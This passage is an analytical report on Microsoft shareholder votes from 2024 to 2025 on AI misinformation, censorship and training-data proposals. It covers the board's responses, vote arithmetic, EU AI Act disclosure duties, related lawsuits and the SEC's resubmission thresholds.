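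They had a tactical reason to be careful. A third vote would have raised the support required for resubmission to 25%, a level the proposal had never reached at Microsoft. Another result around 20% could therefore have kept the subject off the ballot for about three years. It is unknown whether this influenced Arjuna.

The proposal could still return. In September 2026, Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 despite the SEC's plan to rescind Rule 14a-8 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

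### The opposite worry

A proposal on the 2025 ballot raised the opposite concern, asking for a report on the risks of censorship in generative AI. The proposal, in PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*, objects to Microsoft's rules against AI-generated hate speech on the grounds that they conflict with the company's commitments to fairness and free expression. Lamb had told the 2024 meeting that the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years. The 2025 filer cited the Forum's ranking as an example of powerful voices calling for more censorship.

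A company can check an election date fairly easily, but many political claims are disputed, so a filter strict enough to catch more falsehoods will probably also block some legitimate speech. A useful report on Microsoft's safeguards would count both the harmful content they missed and the legitimate content they blocked. The Designer figures cover only the harmful images that got through, not the acceptable requests that the stronger safeguards refused.

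Microsoft (2025) counted 35,508,084 votes for the censorship proposal and 5,104,188,603 against, or 0.69% support. The misinformation proposal had won about 27 times as many votes the year before. A separate proposal about censorship and Microsoft's European security programme received 0.79%. Investors were evidently far more willing to ask Microsoft about false content than about censorship.

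## What did investors ask about AI training data, and how did the board answer?

The proposal on AI training data came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative nonprofit in Falls Church, Virginia. On its website, the Center asks whistleblowers for tips about government corruption and diversity programmes at their workplaces. Its politics are far from those of Arjuna Capital, which wanted Microsoft to do more about misinformation. The Center puts the word "misinformation" in quotation marks and warns that the US government wants control over AI to control speech.

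The two filers nevertheless asked for almost the same kind of report. The Center wanted Microsoft to publish, within a year of the meeting and annually after that:

- the risks to its operations and finances, and to public welfare, from "unethical or improper usage of external data" in developing and training its AI
- the steps it takes to reduce those risks
- how it measures whether the steps work

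Like Arjuna, the Center let Microsoft leave out proprietary and legally privileged information. It did not define "unethical" or "improper", so Microsoft would have had a lot of freedom over which practices to cover.

### The case for a report

AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, images and other data. The Center's worry was that the public internet might not hold enough good material, and that developers would turn to personal information, copyrighted works and their customers' business secrets. It gave five reasons to worry about Microsoft in particular:

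- A lawsuit accused OpenAI, whose models Microsoft uses, of taking private conversations, medical data and information about children from the web without permission.
- The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023.
- Microsoft had announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots of whatever the user does and makes them searchable. Critics called it a privacy violation and a security risk.
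- Microsoft or OpenAI might use confidential information that customers type into their services.
- OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board.

The New York Times lawsuit is the best of these, because Microsoft is a defendant and the dispute is about training data. Recall and Nakasone are much less relevant to the request. The Center offered no evidence that Recall's screenshots were used for training. The point about customers' secrets was a suspicion, since the Center wrote that the companies "may" do this, but a good report could have shown whether it was true.

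The National Legal and Policy Center's *The case for voting FOR Proposal 9 on the 2024 Proxy Ballot*, an exempt solicitation from November 2024, added two broader arguments. One was about Microsoft's ties to the US government, which by the Center's figures spends $10 billion to $15 billion a year on IT and software contracts. The Center said Microsoft wins 25% to 30% of its contracts without competitive bidding, and that officials might use this business as leverage to get concessions on surveillance or speech. It called this "entirely possible" but did not claim that it had happened. A report on training data would be an unlikely place to find evidence of such pressure.

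The Center's other argument was that privacy could be a selling point. It cited a Bloomberg forecast that the generative AI market could reach $1.3 trillion by 2032, which would make each percentage point of market share worth $13 billion. It also quoted McKinsey, the consulting firm, on customers who leave companies whose data practices they distrust. But in the same passage, McKinsey says many people set their privacy concerns aside when a product is critically important. This applies to much of Microsoft's business, since office workers can't easily stop using software their employer has chosen.

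The memo is on firmer ground about fines. The EU's data protection law allows penalties of up to 4% of a company's global annual revenue. On Microsoft's FY2024 revenue:

4% × $245.1 billion = $9.8 billion

This is a ceiling, and the Center did not estimate how likely any fine was. Its case was that shareholders couldn't estimate it either.

### The board's reply

The board called the report unnecessary because Microsoft had already explained in public how it sources data. It pointed to model cards (fact sheets about individual AI models), transparency notes about its AI services, and blog posts. It then listed five kinds of data that Microsoft trains on:

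- public data, mostly from standard machine learning datasets and web crawls, in which software copies pages automatically
- data that Microsoft gets through deals with publishers and copyright owners
- data from some of its consumer services, such as Bing search queries, but not from its business services
- synthetic data, which Microsoft makes by prompting language models and then filters for quality
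- feedback from AI trainers, employees and red teamers

Microsoft said it does not take material from behind a paywall or login, or from sites on the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets. It also skips sites that opt out, which owners can do by adding a NO ARCHIVE tag to pages. Microsoft said it respects robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit.

In August 2024 Microsoft announced that it would train AI on consumers' chats with Copilot, its AI assistant, after removing anything that could identify a person. Consumers would be able to opt out, and the change did not apply to commercial customers.

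The board described the steps Microsoft takes fairly specifically, but it said almost nothing about the other parts of the request. It did not mention the New York Times lawsuit or any other cost that Microsoft might face over its data. It also gave no measure of how well the steps work, such as how often the crawler copies a page that has opted out, or how often names or addresses survive in the "cleaned" Copilot chats. Microsoft could check both by sampling, and it had already published a failure rate for the safeguards on its image generator.

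The opt-out system is also incomplete, because a newspaper can tag its own pages but not copies of its articles that others have posted elsewhere. The piracy list catches some of those copies and presumably misses many. The board did not name the "industry-standard" datasets, so outsiders could not check how their compilers had treated copyright.

### Is OpenAI's data Microsoft's problem?

Finally, the board argued that OpenAI is a separate organisation that manages its own data sourcing. It referred shareholders to a blog post that OpenAI published in May 2024.

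The Center had asked about risks to Microsoft, which relied on OpenAI's models for Copilot even though OpenAI is a separate company. If a court restricted those models, Microsoft's products would suffer no matter who had collected the data. The New York Times had sued both companies. Microsoft has also voluntarily taken on legal risk from Copilot, whoever trained the model. Since 2023 it has promised to defend commercial customers, under certain conditions, if copyright owners sue them over Copilot's output.

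The board would have had a better argument if it had said that Microsoft doesn't know everything in OpenAI's training sets, or has no right to publish it. Even then, Microsoft could have told shareholders, without listing OpenAI's data, what checks it makes before it builds a product on a supplier's model and who pays if a copyright owner wins a lawsuit.

### The summaries promised under EU law

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a detailed summary of the content they trained on. In 2024 the board promised that Microsoft would start publishing one in 2025. This was the board's strongest point, because a company can't quietly drop a legal duty, which makes it more reliable than a blog post.

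The EU's reporting duty took effect in August 2025, but in Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), issued that October, the board still called the reporting "upcoming". It said Microsoft would complete the EU's template "with specific models" but did not name them. This does not necessarily mean that Microsoft broke the law, since the Act gives models that were on the market before August 2025 another two years to comply. The board added that California would require similar reporting from January 2026.

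The board also disclosed that Microsoft was working with regulators to make sure it could keep "important know-how and trade secrets" confidential. Any AI company would want this, but it weakens the argument that shareholders should wait for the official summaries, because Microsoft was also trying to limit what those summaries might reveal.

Even complete summaries would leave out much of what the Center requested. A summary of a model's training data can help a publisher check whether Microsoft respected its opt-out, but it doesn't cover what a lost lawsuit would cost or how well the privacy filters work. For OpenAI's models, investors would have to look to OpenAI, which, as a developer, has the same duty.

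Luke Perlot, associate director of the National Legal and Policy Center's Corporate Integrity Project, told the December 2025 meeting that Microsoft had made "minimal changes" to its AI reporting, according to the Center's *NLPC Again Presses Microsoft to Increase AI Risk Transparency* (2025).

### The lawsuits

In March 2025, a federal judge allowed the New York Times case to go forward, and it was still unresolved when shareholders met that December. The Times argues that the companies used its articles for training without permission or payment. If it wins, AI developers may have to license far more of their data or do without it. The Center thinks the case alone could cost billions of dollars, but it gave no calculation for that figure.

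The National Legal and Policy Center's *The case to vote FOR Proposal 7 on the 2025 Proxy Ballot* (2025) also cited a January 2025 lawsuit accusing LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, of sharing customers' private messages to train AI. This was a poor example because the plaintiff had dropped the case within days of filing, which the Center did not mention in the memo or at the meeting.

Training data is also at issue in a "stock-drop" suit, in which shareholders seek damages for a fall in the share price that they blame on misleading statements. According to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*, the shareholders allege that Microsoft's leaders praised its AI products while the company broke copyright law to train its models and fell behind its rivals. The suit is an example of the financial risk that the Center wanted Microsoft to assess, and it could cost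 the company money even if no publisher ever wins a case against it.

### Why did it get twice the support?

The data proposal won 36.19% of votes cast in 2024, and the misinformation proposal won 18.67%. The two requests took nearly the same form, so their form can't explain the gap in votes or Glass Lewis' advice.

Subtracting one vote count from the other shows how large the shift was:

| | AI data sourcing | AI misinformation | Difference |
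|---|---|---|---|
| For | 1,803,298,481 | 956,598,432 | +846,700,049 |
| Against | 3,179,152,976 | 4,167,583,544 | −988,430,568 |
| Abstain | 216,640,857 | 74,910,338 | +141,730,519 |

At least 847 million shares, or 11.4% of the company, backed the data proposal but not the misinformation one. Even Vanguard, with 9.06%, could not have accounted for this alone. Dozens of combinations of shareholders would roughly fit. For example, BlackRock and State Street together held 11.34%, according to Glass Lewis, while Vanguard and FMR, the parent of Fidelity, held 11.63%. The fund-by-fund voting records that US managers file with the SEC are a much better guide than the size of these holdings to who voted differently on the two proposals.

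Advice from ISS, the other large proxy adviser, could also explain the gap if ISS backed one proposal and opposed the other. This is a guess that would need to be checked against the ISS reports.

In 2025, the Center explained the first vote by writing that shareholders "saw through" the board's attempt to treat OpenAI's practices as someone else's business. But the board repeated the OpenAI argument almost word for word that year, and support for the proposal collapsed. By the Center's reasoning, the second vote would mean that shareholders had come to accept the argument. More likely, neither vote is good evidence of what they thought of it.

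Microsoft's existing disclosures are a more plausible reason. The board could point to a transparency report with test results on misinformation, but only to scattered model cards and blog posts, with no results, on training data. The New York Times lawsuit also gave investors a specific dispute to worry about. Copyright and privacy concern people of all political views, while some investors see fighting misinformation as censorship. These explanations fit the vote, but none comes from investors' own accounts of their reasons.

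The extra abstentions are just as hard to interpret. They total 142 million shares, about 1.9% of the company, so any one of the seven largest holders could account for all of them. They could equally have come from many smaller investors who liked the request but not the filer, or who thought "unethical" was too vague.

### The fall to 13%

The Center filed the same request again in 2025 under a new title, *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight*. In the supporting argument, the Center added that Microsoft was now developing more of its own models, had no public metrics for its work on data ethics, and had gone ahead and released Recall.

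Support for the proposal fell to 13.36%, with 683,895,858 votes for, 4,435,809,588 against and 63,749,211 abstentions. It received about 1.12 billion fewer votes in favor than a year earlier, a drop of 62%. Turnout barely changed, so most of those shares must have been voted against it this time.

Shareholders had become a little cooler towards outside proposals in general, as two others that were on the ballot in both years show:

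| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 | Proportion of support lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training data | 36.19% | 13.36% | 63% |
| Human rights hotspots | 32.03% | 27.48% | 14% |
| Oil and gas | 9.71% | 8.75% | 10% |

The data proposal would have received about 31% of the vote if its support had fallen at the same rate as support for the hotspots proposal. Most of the drop is due to something specific to the data proposal.

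The best-documented possible explanation for the fall in support is Microsoft's lobbying of its shareholders. The board reported that during FY2025 the company had approached investors holding over 35% of its shares to discuss its practices and the laws on AI training, and had also talked to the Center. Those investors held more than twice as many shares as the number whose support the proposal lost, so the lobbying was large enough to explain the fall. But some of them may not have agreed to talk, and those who did may not have changed their minds.

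Microsoft also had a better legal argument by then. The EU had not yet issued its template in 2024. By October 2025 it had, the duty had begun and California's rules were weeks away, so the board could write that existing requirements "largely" covered the request. Investors who wanted disclosure and didn't much care who required it could reasonably have decided that the new rules were enough. A proxy adviser that had backed the proposal in 2024 could have reasoned the same way. A change of position by a few large managers or an adviser would produce a fall this sudden, but none of them has publicly tied its vote to the new rules.

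It seems less likely that the Center drove supporters away. In its 2025 memo, the Center repeated most of the 2024 one, including the passages on surveillance, and also urged votes for the two censorship proposals, each of which received under 1% of the vote. Investors who disliked the Center's politics already had that reason to vote against the proposal in 2024.

### Can it return?

The second vote matters for more than pride. It was the subject's second in five years, so the proposal needed 15% to clear the SEC's resubmission threshold, and the 36% from 2024 no longer counted. The shortfall was small:

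15% × 5,119,705,446 votes cast = 767,955,817

767,955,817 − 683,895,858 = 84,059,959

Microsoft may use this ground to refuse a third attempt in 2026, but it doesn't have to. It would not have had that option if holders of about 84 million more shares, or 1.1% of the company, had voted for the proposal instead of against it. The rule covers proposals on "substantially the same" subject, so a new title would not avoid the rule.

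SEC staff no longer judge such disputes, and Microsoft has shown it will act without them. In 2025 it asked the staff to support leaving out John Chevedden's proposal for an independent board chair. The US government shut down before the staff answered, and Microsoft left the proposal out anyway, according to Manifest's *Microsoft Shareholder Proposal No Action SEC*.

In 2026, the Center turned to a different subject and asked Microsoft to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals whatever the SEC does to Rule 14a-8. Mr. CorpGov (2026) reported in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* that the Center won a settlement. Microsoft's promise to keep those rights through 2027 comes from that settlement. Because a shareholder may submit only one proposal per meeting, the Center had probably used up its place for 2026. A third vote on training data that year would have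 required another shareholder to file the proposal and Microsoft to be willing to print it.

Shareholders next vote on 8 December 2026. Proposal 5 on that ballot concerns how customers use Microsoft's AI and cloud services. It asks for a report on whether the company's human rights checks work, including whether military customers misuse its technology. The request won just over 26% of the vote in 2025. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) puts the filers' combined holdings at more than $300 million, up from $80 million the year before. The Center, by comparison, told the SEC in 2025 that it owned no more than $5 million of Microsoft's shares.
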